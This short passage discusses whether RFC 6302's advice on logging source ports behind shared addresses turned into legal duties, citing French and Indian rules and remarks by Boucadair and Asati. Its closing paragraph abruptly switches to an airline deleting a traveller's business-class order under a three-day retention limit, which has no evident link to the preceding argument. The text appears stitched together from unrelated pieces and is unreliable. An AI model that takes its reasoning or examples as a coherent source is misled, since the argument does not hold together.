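RFC 6302 provides little evidence that recommendations turn into requirements. Port logging was still rare after seven years, so if the recommendation became a duty anywhere, few server operators seem to have complied. Governments did impose related duties. Boucadair mentioned in 2014 that France had changed its criminal procedure the year before to take account of shared addresses. Asati, in *ISP CGN logging inc. Destination*, points to an Indian government mandate that internet providers log the addresses and ports at both ends of a connection, but RFC 6302 expressly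 excluded those providers' logs. Boucadair also described RFC 6302 as a way to meet requirements that some countries already had, so in those countries the law came before the recommendation.

The worry is therefore reasonable but unproven, and it also applies to advice that favours privacy. If contracts had made Andersdotter's three-day limit a general rule for agents' requests, the airline would have deleted the business-class order of 14 November about two weeks before the traveller noticed the mistake.
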